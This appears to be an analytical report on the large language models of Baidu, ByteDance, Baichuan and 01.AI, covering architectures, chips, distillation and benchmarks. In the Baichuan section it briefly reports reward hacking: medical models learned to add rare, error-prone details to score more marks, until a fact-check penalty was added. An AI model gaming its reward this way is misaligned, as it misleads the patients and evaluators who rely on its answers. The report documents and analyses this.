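# Baidu, ByteDance, Baichuan and 01.AI: four Beijing developers of large AI models

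## The four companies, and Baidu's Ernie models

Baidu, ByteDance, Baichuan and 01.AI are four Beijing companies that have released large language models since 2023. Baidu and ByteDance already had big businesses to fund the work. Baidu, which Robin Li co-founded in 2000, runs a search engine and earns its money from advertising and, increasingly, cloud computing. It unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023. ByteDance, which Zhang Yiming founded in 2012, earns its money from advertising and shopping on Douyin and TikTok. It launched its chatbot, Doubao, in August 2023. Baichuan and 01.AI began as start-ups funded by investors. Wang Xiaochuan, who had earlier built the search engine Sogou, founded Baichuan in April 2023, and it now concentrates on medical AI. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI the same year. It now sells AI services to businesses, largely built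 on other developers' models.

All four companies started with pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. The model reads and writes in tokens, each often a word or part of one, and stores what it learns in its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token through only a few of the network's many blocks, so a huge model uses only a small share of its parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download and run.

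Pretraining needs thousands of advanced chips, most of which come from Nvidia. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 to China, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department extended this requirement to advanced chips of that class in general. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which pass data between chips more slowly. New rules in October 2023 covered those too, and Nvidia brought out the much weaker H20. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025 but reversed the block that summer. Since January 2026 it has considered licences for the stronger H200 case by case, and a rule of November 2026 covers overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese government has pressed firms to buy Chinese-designed AI chips.

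Chinese rules affect the launch of a model more than its training. Under interim measures in force since 15 August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. The measures exempt systems not offered to the public. Baidu, ByteDance and Baichuan were among the first companies to clear the process, at the end of August 2023.

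### From Ernie Bot to open weights

Robin Li presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 using recorded demonstrations, and for five months Baidu admitted only users from a waiting list. It opened the chatbot to everyone once the regulator had cleared it. Ernie 4.0 followed in October 2023, and Baidu charged a monthly fee to use it. Throughout these years, Baidu kept its models' weights private and sold access to the models through its cloud.

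Li defended this on business grounds. He called open-source AI a "wealth trap", according to *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026), and held that only closed systems could make money. In 2024 he predicted that open models would fall further and further behind. His position depended on that forecast, since customers will pay for a closed model only while the free ones are clearly worse.

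In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones of the time, and the forecast proved wrong. Within weeks Baidu announced that Ernie Bot would become free and that its next generation would have open weights. It published ten Ernie 4.5 models on schedule at the end of June 2025, under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use, as TechNode (2025) reported. The smallest has 0.3 billion parameters. The largest has 424 billion, of which 47 billion are active, according to its model card, Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B-Base*. Baidu offers the weights in two formats, one for its own PaddlePaddle software and one for PyTorch. Most developers elsewhere use PyTorch, so that format matters if Baidu wants to win back people who had switched to DeepSeek.

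Baidu went back to keeping its weights private with Ernie 5.0, which it showed in November 2025 and formally released in January 2026. Baidu's researchers give no reason in their technical report, but it was probably commercial. Open models bring developers to Baidu's tools and perhaps to its cloud, and Baidu could no longer charge much for a mid-sized model when rivals gave theirs away, but it could still sell a flagship. Few outsiders could have run Ernie 5.0 anyway, because at one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill about thirty Nvidia chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

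### How Ernie 5.0 works

Most systems that produce pictures or speech as well as text attach separate generators to a finished language model. In the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), Baidu's ERNIE team argues that with this approach, improving one skill weakens another. The team trained Ernie 5.0 on text, images, video and audio together from the start, and turned each into a sequence for the model to continue.

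The common objective is called next-group-of-tokens prediction. For text, the model predicts the next token and, as an extra exercise, a few later ones. For an image, it predicts a coarse version first, then finer and finer versions, predicting all the tokens of each at once. For video, it does the same for each frame, based on the frames before it. Sound is divided into 12.5 steps per second, each represented by a stack of codes that the model predicts in order. The first code carries roughly the content of the speech, and the later ones add things like timbre and rhythm.

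Ernie 5.0 is not completely unified. Turning a picture into tokens loses detail, so to understand pictures the model uses richer features that the system extracts before that step. The main model also generates pictures only at low resolution, and a second model, trained separately, sharpens them.

Ernie 4.5 reserved some experts for particular kinds of data. Ernie 5.0 has one pool for all data, and its router chooses experts based on a token's internal representation, without a label for whether the token came from text or audio. Some experts still became specialized and are active almost entirely for one medium, while others are active for every medium. Image and video understanding use many of the same experts, as do image and video generation, but there is little overlap between understanding and generation. The team interprets this as structure the router learned by itself, which seems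 fair. But they did not train an otherwise equal model with separate pools, so how much the shared pool improves quality is unknown.

The model is extremely sparse. Baidu's team describes it only as a "trillion-parameter" model with under 3 per cent of its parameters active; The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* puts the total at roughly 2.4 trillion. At that size, each token uses fewer than 72 billion parameters. That is at most about one and a half times the 47 billion used by the largest Ernie 4.5, although the model is more than five times as large.

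Elastic training is the part with the most obvious commercial use, because it lets Baidu extract smaller models from a large one without pretraining them again. Developers normally make each smaller model separately, either by pretraining it or by pruning or distilling the large one. Baidu's team instead varied the network during pretraining. They ran it with some layers missing a quarter of the time, limited the router to a random subset of the experts a fifth of the time, and lowered the number of experts per token a fifth of the time. The smaller networks share their parameters with the full one, so both improve together.

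The team first tried this on a small model with 3.2 billion parameters, measuring its error in predicting data it had not seen. Ordinary training gave an error of 1.945. Training with a varying number of active experts raised the error slightly, to 1.969, and cutting the active experts per token from eight to two then raised it only to 2.003. Removing half of the model's 64 experts had a much larger effect, raising the error from 1.964 to 2.218.

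At full scale, shrinking the model barely lowered its scores. Baidu extracted a smaller model from an experimental Ernie 5.0, keeping 35.8 per cent of the total parameters and 53.7 per cent of the active ones. The smaller model averaged 75.17 across seven benchmarks, against 75.55 for the full model. Before this comparison, it had gone through its own later stages of training, which required far less compute than a second pretraining run would have.

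Those later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and good attempts earn a reward. Producing the attempts took more than 90 per cent of the time, and a few very long answers could leave a batch of chips idle. An earlier remedy was to move on once enough answers had arrived, but that favours short answers and therefore easy problems. Baidu's team kept the problems in their original order and used the waiting time to start on later batches. The model learned nothing from a problem if every attempt failed, so the team supplied the opening of a worked solution and shortened this hint as the model improved.

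### Where Ernie stands

In January 2026, Ernie 5.0 scored 1,460 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It ranked eighth overall and first among Chinese models.

Baidu's own test results were more mixed. VentureBeat noted at the launch that the company did not claim broad superiority in general language reasoning. In its technical report, however, Baidu claims that Ernie 5.0 matches or beats GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on most benchmarks of general reasoning, mathematics and coding. The report's own table does not support this. Of the ten benchmarks in those categories, Ernie 5.0 beats GPT-5 on three and DeepSeek on four. On HMMT, a hard mathematics competition, it scored 79.58 to GPT-5's 93.30. Its strengths were recalling facts and following several instructions at once. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 74.01 to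 Gemini 3 Pro's 69.33. Baidu acknowledges a "moderate gap" to Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest reasoning.

Elastic training allowed Baidu to extract Ernie 5.1 from Ernie 5.0 in May 2026. The new model has about a third of Ernie 5.0's parameters and about half its active parameters, almost the same proportions as the experimental model. Baidu put its pretraining cost at 6 per cent of what comparable models need. As The Decoder pointed out, that figure excludes the Ernie 5.0 training run on which Ernie 5.1 was built, so it measures the cost of adding a model to the family rather than of building one from scratch. Baidu then trained separate specialist models for code, reasoning and agent tasks and distilled them into a single model. A preview of Ernie 5.1 came thirteenth on the text Arena with 1,476 points. Baidu did not release these weights either, so outsiders cannot check the efficiency claims.

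Baidu has returned to open weights with its newest model, Ernie 5.5 Flash. It published the base model, which has only been pretrained, on 5 November 2026. On 11 November it released a version further trained for coding and agent work on its cloud, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026), and it published that version's weights on 24 November. The second version has an Apache 2.0 licence, while the base model has separate terms, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

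Ernie 5.5 Flash is small compared with its predecessors, with 280 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active. According to Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), the company pretrained it from scratch on 33.5 trillion tokens rather than extracting it from Ernie 5.0, and aimed for low running costs from the outset. Long documents normally take a lot of memory because a model keeps a record of every earlier token in every layer. In Ernie 5.5 Flash, only one layer in seven does this. The others compress each run of 128 tokens into a single entry and keep only the most recent tokens in full. Baidu also found that a single router's scores only weakly reflected how useful each expert was, so it switched to several routers that score the experts jointly.

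| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 (largest) | June 2025 | 424 billion | 47 billion | Open |
| Ernie 5.0 | January 2026 | about 2.4 trillion | under 72 billion | Closed |
| Ernie 5.1 | May 2026 | about a third of Ernie 5.0 | about half of Ernie 5.0 | Closed |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash | November 2026 | 280 billion | 14 billion | Open |

Baidu's position against its rivals has slipped since January. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces the Arena's overall ranking for the last week of August 2026, in which the best Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3 Max, in tenth place with 1,489 points. IT之家 also highlights Chinese models from Zhipu and Alibaba, but none from Baidu. The model in thirtieth place had 1,473 points, more than Ernie 5.0 had when it ranked eighth in January, though scores on the site drift as new models enter. Ernie 5.5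 Flash came out too late for that list. It is also the economy model of its generation, and Baidu's list of releases shows no larger Ernie 5.5.

On 12 November 2026, Li told Baidu's annual conference that the company would keep investing in more advanced foundation models while also tuning models for particular applications, according to 第一财经's *百度推出两款文心应用模型* (2026). Both models Baidu launched that day were tuned for particular applications.

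### Kunlun chips

Unlike Baichuan and 01.AI, Baidu has its own chip business. It announced its Kunlun line in 2018 and brought out a second generation in 2021. Its large clusters use the third generation, the P800. Baidu announced a cluster of 10,000 P800s in February 2025 and one of 30,000 that April, which Li said could train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. In November 2025 Baidu announced plans for two more chips, the M100, mainly for running models, in early 2026 and the M300, for training as well, in early 2027. It also planned machines that join 256 chips, and later 512.

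Baidu has used Kunlun chips to train some models, as well as to run finished ones. The clearest case is Qianfan-VL, a group of models for images and text with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Baidu's cloud division published them in September 2025 and reported training them entirely on P800s, with 5,000 chips on a single job. The Information reported the same month that Baidu was experimenting with the P800 for new versions of Ernie.

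The evidence suggests that Baidu trained its flagship Ernie models on Nvidia chips. Baidu reported training the largest Ernie 4.5 text model on 2,016 H800s, a chip that Nvidia has been unable to sell freely in China since October 2023. The Ernie 5.0 team does not name its chips, but it describes GPU nodes and a memory tool based on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and never mentions Baidu's own Kunlun chips. This doesn't prove that Ernie 5.0 was pretrained on Nvidia hardware, but the description would be odd if Baidu had used its own.

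The Ernie 5.0 report also shows that sparse models only partly make up for a shortage of chips. They need less computation, but every expert must still be stored in some chip's memory, and tokens must be sent between machines to reach the right experts. The team lists both as major problems, and wrote software that moves data off a chip whenever its memory runs out. The H800's particular weakness, slow links between chips, would make the communication problem worse.

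Baidu now wants outside investors to help pay for the chips. Its chip unit, Kunlunxin, filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on 1 January 2026 and is to remain a Baidu subsidiary afterwards. By late June it was seeking a valuation of US$50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information that Reuters could not immediately verify. Kunlunxin had reportedly asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times the value of the shares they wanted. If so, its orders will be a poor measure of demand for the chips themselves. There is some outside demand, though. 杨 (2026), in *消息称百度旗下昆仑芯瞄准 500 亿美元估值，计划赴港 IPO*, cites a source who named Tencent as a customer and repeats an earlier rumour that ByteDance was considering buying the chips.

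## ByteDance's Doubao and its Seed research team

ByteDance's research team, Seed, trains its AI models. Doubao is the company's consumer app and also the name under which it sells the models in China, so Doubao 2.1 and Seed 2.1 are the same model. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, sells other companies access to the models. By June 2026 the models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day, over ten times as many as a year earlier, according to 张 in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*. Volcano Engine put its share of the Chinese market for models served from public clouds at 49.5 per cent.

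Doubao had 419 million users in September 2026, according to QuestMobile's autumn report on Chinese app use, which counts each person once across the app and its mini-programs. Among ByteDance's apps in China, only Douyin and the short-drama app Hongguo had more users. The average user opened Doubao 72 times that month, against 65.9 times for DeepSeek and fewer than 20 for Baidu's Ernie, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Doubao's average had fallen by 6.1 per cent since June, while DeepSeek's had risen by 5.8 per cent. Doubao's may have fallen because it added casual users, who open the app less often.

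ByteDance is further behind in office work. Its office agent, Doubao Work, had 19.3 million monthly users in October, while Alibaba's Qwen had 46.7 million and Tencent's WorkBuddy 36.7 million, as 界面's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026) reported. On 12 November ByteDance added newer models from Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek to Doubao Work, according to 每日经济新闻's *豆包工作接入更多模型 并推出限时额度优惠* (2026). So ByteDance can keep customers who prefer a rival's model, which gives Seed some time to catch up.

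### Seed 2.0 and its successors

ByteDance released Seed 2.0 on 14 February 2026 as three general-purpose models, Pro, Lite and Mini, and a separate model for code. Seed's researchers had studied how companies used the earlier models through Volcano Engine. The largest share of requests involved charts, reports and other untidy documents, so the team concentrated on improving how the models read long material and follow instructions with many steps.

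Seed 2.0 ranked sixth for text and third for images on LMArena two days after its release, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). In ByteDance's own tests, the Pro version beat GPT-5.2 on SuperGPQA, a broad test of specialist knowledge, and roughly matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in science. ByteDance also reported gold-medal results on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the ICPC programming contest. The team acknowledged that a model that solves contest problems may still fail to build a small working app in one go, and that Seed 2.0 trailed the best models on some of the hardest tests.

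Seed 2.1 followed on 23 June 2026, in Pro and Turbo versions. ByteDance also offers Evolving, a version it updates two to four times a month without customers having to change their software. Seed 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million tokens of input and 30 yuan (roughly US$4) per million of output, according to 财经网's *豆包大模型2.1发布，Seedance 2.5将于7月上线* (2026). Turbo costs half as much.

Volcano Engine advertised a much lower average for coding and agent work, 1.96 yuan per million tokens. An agent resends the same files and instructions at every step, and Volcano Engine charges only 1.2 yuan per million tokens for repeated input. The average can be 1.96 yuan only if repeats make up at least 84 per cent of all tokens, so a customer whose work repeats less input will pay a good deal more. ByteDance's discount against rivals also seems to have shrunk. It priced Seed 2.0 at about a tenth of the price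 of comparable models, but said Seed 2.1 Pro was nearly 80 per cent cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6, or roughly a fifth of the price.

In ByteDance's benchmark results, Seed 2.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal Bench, in which a model completes engineering jobs from a command line. It scored 59.8 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, ahead of both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (杨, 2026) reported that the model also had the top score on GDPval, a set of real work tasks from 44 occupations. In one demonstration, the model worked on a chip design for almost 18 hours and produced 1,303 lines of hardware code that passed simulation.

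ByteDance's later decisions fit poorly with these results. *消息称字节跳动豆包大模型2.2将推迟发布，原计划8月推出* (2026), an IT之家 article citing people close to the company, reports that ByteDance postponed Doubao 2.2, planned for August, to train it further in coding, tool use and agent work. These people said ByteDance hoped that by the end of the year Seed's coding would make the kind of impact that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had made. If ByteDance had matched the best American models at coding, it would have had little reason to chase two Chinese start-ups. The most likely explanation is that the benchmarks in the June announcement overstated the model's ability.

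Seed has done better in video. ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026. The model generates up to 30 seconds of video with sound in one pass and accepts pictures, clips and recordings as references, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Its predecessor had set off a dispute with Hollywood in February, when users made clips with film stars and studio characters. Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, and the Motion Picture Association accused the company of using copyrighted works without permission. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards.

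### The decision against distillation

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the Seed team in July 2026 that the company would not rely on distillation, even if that meant falling behind for a time. The Information reported this on 5 August, and the next day the chief executive, Liang Rubo, told all staff that ByteDance would accept a short-term lag in language models.

Zhu Wenjia, a Seed manager responsible for training after pretraining, gave the reasons publicly on 3 December 2026 at an award ceremony for ByteDance's student scholarships. According to *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026), this was the first time anyone in Seed's management had systematically explained its technical strategy to outsiders. Zhu acknowledged that distillation is the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months, but he had two objections to it.

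One argument is that distillation will become less useful. A model learns more from a stronger one if it can see the reasoning as well as the answers. Zhu expects that reasoning to become harder to read because models will do more of it in latent space, using internal numbers rather than words. The reasoning text that developers can still collect may be odd and of little use for training. This is plausible, but it is a better argument against depending on distillation in future than against using it now. Answers and finished work will also stay readable, since customers need them.

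Zhu considers it more important that distillation hides whether a team's own work is any good. If developers add several trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data after pretraining, the model improves quickly, and they can no longer tell how much the pretraining contributed. They also do not know how the rival produced the data, so they gain no method to develop further. A team could partly solve this problem by testing the model before adding the data, or by training a second copy without it. But early tests predict a model's final abilities only roughly, and a second copy requires more computing power. I think Zhu's case is strongest here, because a company that wants to overtake its rivals has to know which of its own ideas work.

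Both objections concern other companies' models. They do not apply to Baidu's distillation of its own specialist models into Ernie 5.1, because Baidu knows how it made them. Outsiders cannot check whether Seed keeps to the policy, because Seed does not publish its training data. Some output from other companies' models probably gets into that data anyway, since text from the web now includes a great deal of it.

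Zhu acknowledged that Seed was still considerably behind frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In the speech, reproduced in 财联社's *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026), he explained that these labs had seen by late 2024 that models improve when they use more computation on each answer, and that AI coding then advanced faster than Seed had expected. The frontier labs also get more valuable data from their users. Zhu conceded that ByteDance was not certain of reaching the top, and that if it fell behind it could end up in a very weak position or suffer heavy losses. According to 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, Zhang told staff that Seed would catch up in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

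### What it costs to make training data

A company that does not distil has to produce its own synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. Zhu cited an industry guess that the frontier labs pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use, and that at least half of those tokens may be synthetic. He added that a developer might have to generate 1,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion worth keeping.

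A rough calculation shows how much computing power this takes. To write one token, a model performs about two operations for each active parameter. To learn from one token, it needs about six, because training also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, a size chosen only for illustration, the totals are:

- generating the data: 2 × 50 billion × 1,000 trillion = 1×10^26 operations
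- pretraining on 200 trillion tokens: 6 × 50 billion × 200 trillion = 6×10^25 operations

Generating the synthetic half of the data therefore takes about 1.7 times as much computation as the whole pretraining run. This ratio is the same for any model size, as long as the model generating the data is the same size as the one trained on them. A smaller generating model would need less computation, but more of its text might be unusable. Generation alone would take more than nine months on 10,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

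A shortage of data is therefore largely a shortage of chips. Distillation is tempting for the same reason, since the rival has already paid for the computation. It helps Chinese companies that generating data does not require thousands of chips working in step. Separate groups of chips can each generate part of the data, so slow connections between them matter much less than in pretraining, and weaker or domestic chips can do some of the work.

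### Larger models, fewer projects

ByteDance has not invested in any other company that makes general models because, Zhu said, it needs to concentrate its resources. He wants Seed's next model to be much larger. He argued that small models may handle everyday tasks well but reach their limits on rare ones, and that a larger model is better at learning valuable information that appears only a few times in the training data.

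Because ByteDance has fewer chips than it would like, Seed also tries to get more out of each one. Zhu said that MegaScale, Seed's 2023 training system, used more than 55 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity, at least 1.3 times the share used by the main open-source tools. Another method, Hyper-Connections, gives a network several parallel streams for carrying information between layers, instead of the usual single stream that each layer reads from and adds its result to. Zhu said that this made a mixture-of-experts model learn 1.8 times as fast. Seed's small Ouro models pass each token through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Seed has published much of this work, and DeepSeek built on Hyper-Connections for its V4 model.

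TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) reports that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters in August 2026, but that the plan was at an early stage. In November, 钛媒体 relayed a foreign report that Seed was already pretraining a model with up to 10 trillion parameters. Even a model with 5 trillion would take up about twice as much chip memory as Ernie 5.0.

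The same press reports describe a reorganisation to suit this plan. Seed used to have separate teams for text, code, images and reasoning, each with its own staff for data and later training. In August it reportedly set up four departments that work across these fields: one for pretraining data, one for reinforcement learning, and two for the later training of work and chat products. According to 钛媒体, Seed made the change partly because computing power had become too scarce for many parallel projects.

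Seed also lost more than 70 people in the year to April 2026, about 30 of them to Tencent, according to headlines collected in DoNews' *字节Seed*. In November 钛媒体 reported that Zhou Chang, who had led Seed's work on images and video, had left. The August reorganisation had already moved his original team into the language-model group. Zhou had wanted a single model that both understands and generates pictures, which is close to what Baidu attempted with Ernie 5.0.

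### Money and chips

ByteDance's spending plans have grown quickly. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan (about US$23 billion) for 2026, including 85 billion yuan for AI chips. By May 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that 邓 and 张 cite, managers were considering US$70 billion for 2026 and US$100 billion for 2027, about four times the 2025 level. How much ByteDance can usefully spend depends on which chips it can get.

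Export controls limit the Nvidia chips that ByteDance can buy for use in China, but for a long time it could rent better ones abroad. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend US$6.8 billion outside China that year, largely on training models with advanced Nvidia chips, and US$5.5 billion on chips in China, most of them from Chinese suppliers. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for the advanced AI chips of overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. ByteDance's access to chips abroad is now much less certain and depends in large part on how readily the US government grants those licences.

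ByteDance is also designing its own chips. Its chip team had more than 1,000 people in February 2026 and expected samples of an AI processor, SeedChip, by the end of March, according to a press report that DoNews summarised. ByteDance planned to make at least 100,000 that year. Reuters described SeedChip as a processor for running finished models. If so, it would help ByteDance serve Doubao's users and perhaps generate synthetic data, and would free Nvidia chips for training.

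In his December speech, Zhu also disclosed that ByteDance had pretrained Seed-OSS, a group of open-weight models from August 2025, on Chinese chips (Yicai Global, *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts*). This is good evidence that Chinese chips can handle all of a language model's pretraining. Zhu said the experience would help with larger runs on the next generation of chips.

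It is much weaker evidence about the largest models. Seed-OSS has 36 billion parameters, and ByteDance pretrained it on 12 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that took about 2.6×10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the illustrative run on 200 trillion tokens. Seed-OSS also uses all its parameters for every token, so the chips did not have to exchange data as they would for a large mixture-of-experts model. Zhu did not name the chip or say how many were used, how long the run lasted or how often it failed. Without those figures, outsiders cannot compare the cost with that of Nvidia hardware. He said domestic chips may support large-scale training in future, which suggests that Seed still trains its biggest models on other chips.

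## Why Baichuan and 01.AI stopped competing on general models

ByteDance can fund years of catching up from its advertising income. Baichuan and 01.AI relied on investors' money and small sales, and each stopped training general models within two years of its founding.

### Baichuan's general models

Wang Xiaochuan set out to build a Chinese OpenAI. When he announced Baichuan in April 2023, he expected it to release the best model in China that year, according to DoNews. He also said he wanted to spend the next twenty years contributing to medicine and the life sciences (达摩财经, *百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战*, 2026).

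Baichuan published its first open-weight model in June 2023. Baichuan 2 followed that September, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. According to its technical report, Baichuan trained the models on 2.6 trillion tokens, using a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia A800s. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, training the larger model took about 2×10^23 operations. At the speed Baichuan reported, the cluster could have done that in about 13 days.

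The company then expanded its range with a model that could read 350,000 Chinese characters at once, tools for businesses, and a consumer assistant that it launched alongside Baichuan 4 in May 2024. In July 2024 it raised 5 billion yuan (about US$690 million) from investors including Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, at a valuation of 20 billion yuan.

Press reports in March 2025 said that Baichuan had stopped training new general models and was giving up its business customers outside medicine. It cut the team that served financial companies. In April, in a letter to staff on the company's second anniversary, Wang admitted that Baichuan had tried to do too many things at once and promised to concentrate on medicine.

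Almost all his co-founders had opposed this, according to 达摩财经, because it meant leaving a large market and might make listing the company harder. Hong Tao, who ran sales, left in December 2024, and Chen Weipeng, who led model development, left in March 2025. The last of them, Ru Liyun, had left by July 2026.

### How Baichuan trains its medical models

Baichuan pretrained its first medical model, M1, from scratch on 20 trillion tokens. The training had three stages, moving from general text to basic and then advanced medical material. Baichuan published a version with 14 billion parameters, described in *Baichuan-M1* (2025).

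For M2, in August 2025, Baichuan no longer did its own pretraining. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports that the company started from Qwen2.5-32B, a free base model from Alibaba. Pretraining a model of that size on as many tokens as M1 was trained on would have taken more than twice as much computation as M1 did.

The M2 team first trained Qwen further on textbooks, clinical guidelines and anonymised patient records, mixed with general text and mathematics to preserve its other skills. It then fine-tuned the model on 2 million examples, about a fifth of them medical, and used DeepSeek-R1 to write most of the complex reasoning in them. This technique, called distillation, is a shortcut that ByteDance has since renounced.

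The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. A medical conversation rarely has one right answer that a program can check, so the team built a patient simulator and a second model that writes marking criteria for each conversation. The simulated patients combine real medical histories with invented personalities. Some ask a lot of questions, some wait to be asked, and poorer ones often resist expensive treatment. A judge model marks each reply against the criteria, and the marks become the reward. In a check on 100 cases, the generated criteria agreed with those of medical experts 92.7 per cent of the time, as judged by GPT-4.1.

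Models learned to exploit these criteria. Extra details could earn extra marks, so M2 tended to add rarer ones, which were more likely to be wrong. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) therefore added a fact check, in which one model splits an answer into single claims and another searches medical sources for evidence on each. A strict penalty from the start can teach a model to say as little as possible, so the penalty for unsupported claims stays close to zero until an answer earns about 75 per cent of the available marks, and reaches nearly full strength at 95 per cent.

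The team also scores each exchange in a consultation separately. Repeating a question can cut the reward for that exchange by about 90 per cent, while stiff phrasing cuts it by only about 10 per cent. This lets the model learn which question was a mistake, even when its final diagnosis is right.

### HealthBench and the claim to beat doctors

Baichuan's main evidence for these models is their scores on HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, for which 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, each worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points. A model grades each answer against the criteria for that conversation, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

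Suppose the doctors gave 10 points for sending a patient with chest pain to hospital, 5 for asking about current medicines, and minus 8 for recommending a wrong dose. An answer that sent the patient to hospital but got the dose wrong would score 2 out of 15, or about 13 per cent.

M2 scored 60.1 on this test, according to *China's Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model That Outperforms OpenAI* (zhangxinyue, 2025), and M3 scored 65.1 in January 2026. In June 2026, Baichuan and a Tsinghua University team released M4, which scored 68.6, more than 10 points ahead of GPT-5.5, according to *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (杨, 2026).

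These scores probably overstate how much better the models are at medicine in general. Baichuan ran the tests itself, and it trains its models on rewards that have almost the same form as HealthBench's marks, including the scale from minus 10 to plus 10. The M2 team also used a random subset of HealthBench to measure the effect of one training change, so it did not keep the benchmark entirely separate from development.

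The claim that M3 beats doctors comes from ScanBench, a test that Baichuan built itself. Its 303 cases come from 12 hospital departments, and more than a third of the cases are from general practice. The model or doctor questions a simulated patient, chooses from 38 kinds of medical test, and makes a diagnosis. Each case has a checklist of 20 to 35 things to find out, and GPT-4.1 checks which ones the questions covered. The doctors were attending physicians from top-grade Chinese hospitals, and each had at least five years' experience.

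M3 scored 74.9 for questioning, more than 20 points above the doctors and 12.4 above GPT-5.2. The gap was widest on danger signs, where M3 scored 75.8 and the doctors 40.1. M3 also came first in choosing tests, with 72.1, and in diagnosis, with 74.4.

The questioning score is weak evidence of who is the better doctor, because a checklist averaging 29 items rewards thoroughness, whereas an experienced doctor may stop once the answer is clear. M3 had also practised on very similar simulated patients and checklists. The diagnosis score is better evidence, because a diagnosis is right or wrong regardless of how many questions were asked. Baichuan has shown that M3 is better than these doctors at a structured interview that the company designed. But a doctor cannot examine a simulated patient, and ScanBench does not measure whether real patients would do better.

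Baichuan's figures for hallucinations (invented or false statements) need similar care. It reported a rate of 2.6 per cent for M3 Plus, which links each conclusion to a passage in a medical paper, according to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model M3 Plus with "Evidence Anchoring" Technology* (2026). If Baichuan counts the rate per claim, as it does in training, an answer with about forty claims would contain one error on average. M4's rate was 3.3 per cent, against 3.8 for GPT-5.5, a small lead.

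Hospitals may eventually provide better evidence. 第一财经's *百川智能WAIC首次展现M4专科能力* (2026) reported that the national cancer and children's medical centres were validating specialist versions of M4 in clinical settings by July 2026. 网易智能's *百川医疗增强大模型正式接入"山东省医疗健康人工智能服务平台"* (2026) reported that Shandong province connected M4 to its health AI platform in November.

It is less clear who will pay for Baichuan's medical products. Wang hopes to earn money from patients, drug companies and hospitals, but Baichuan has offered M3 Plus to Chinese healthcare institutions for free, and its family-doctor app competes with one from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. Baichuan plans to go public in 2027, so it has little time to show that the medical business can support itself.

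### 01.AI's Yi models

Kai-Fu Lee's company, 01.AI, started even faster. In November 2023 it released Yi-34B, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters that it had trained on 3.1 trillion tokens. The model led Hugging Face's ranking of open pretrained models. Investors valued 01.AI at more than US$1 billion less than eight months after its founding (Hetzner, 2024, *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming*).

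Within days, developers noticed that Yi-34B had the same architecture as Meta's Llama, with two components renamed. 01.AI called the renaming an oversight and restored the original names. Critics were right that it should have credited Meta clearly. But an architecture is only the plan of a network, and many developers had adopted Llama's. 01.AI had trained its own parameters, and training accounts for nearly all the cost.

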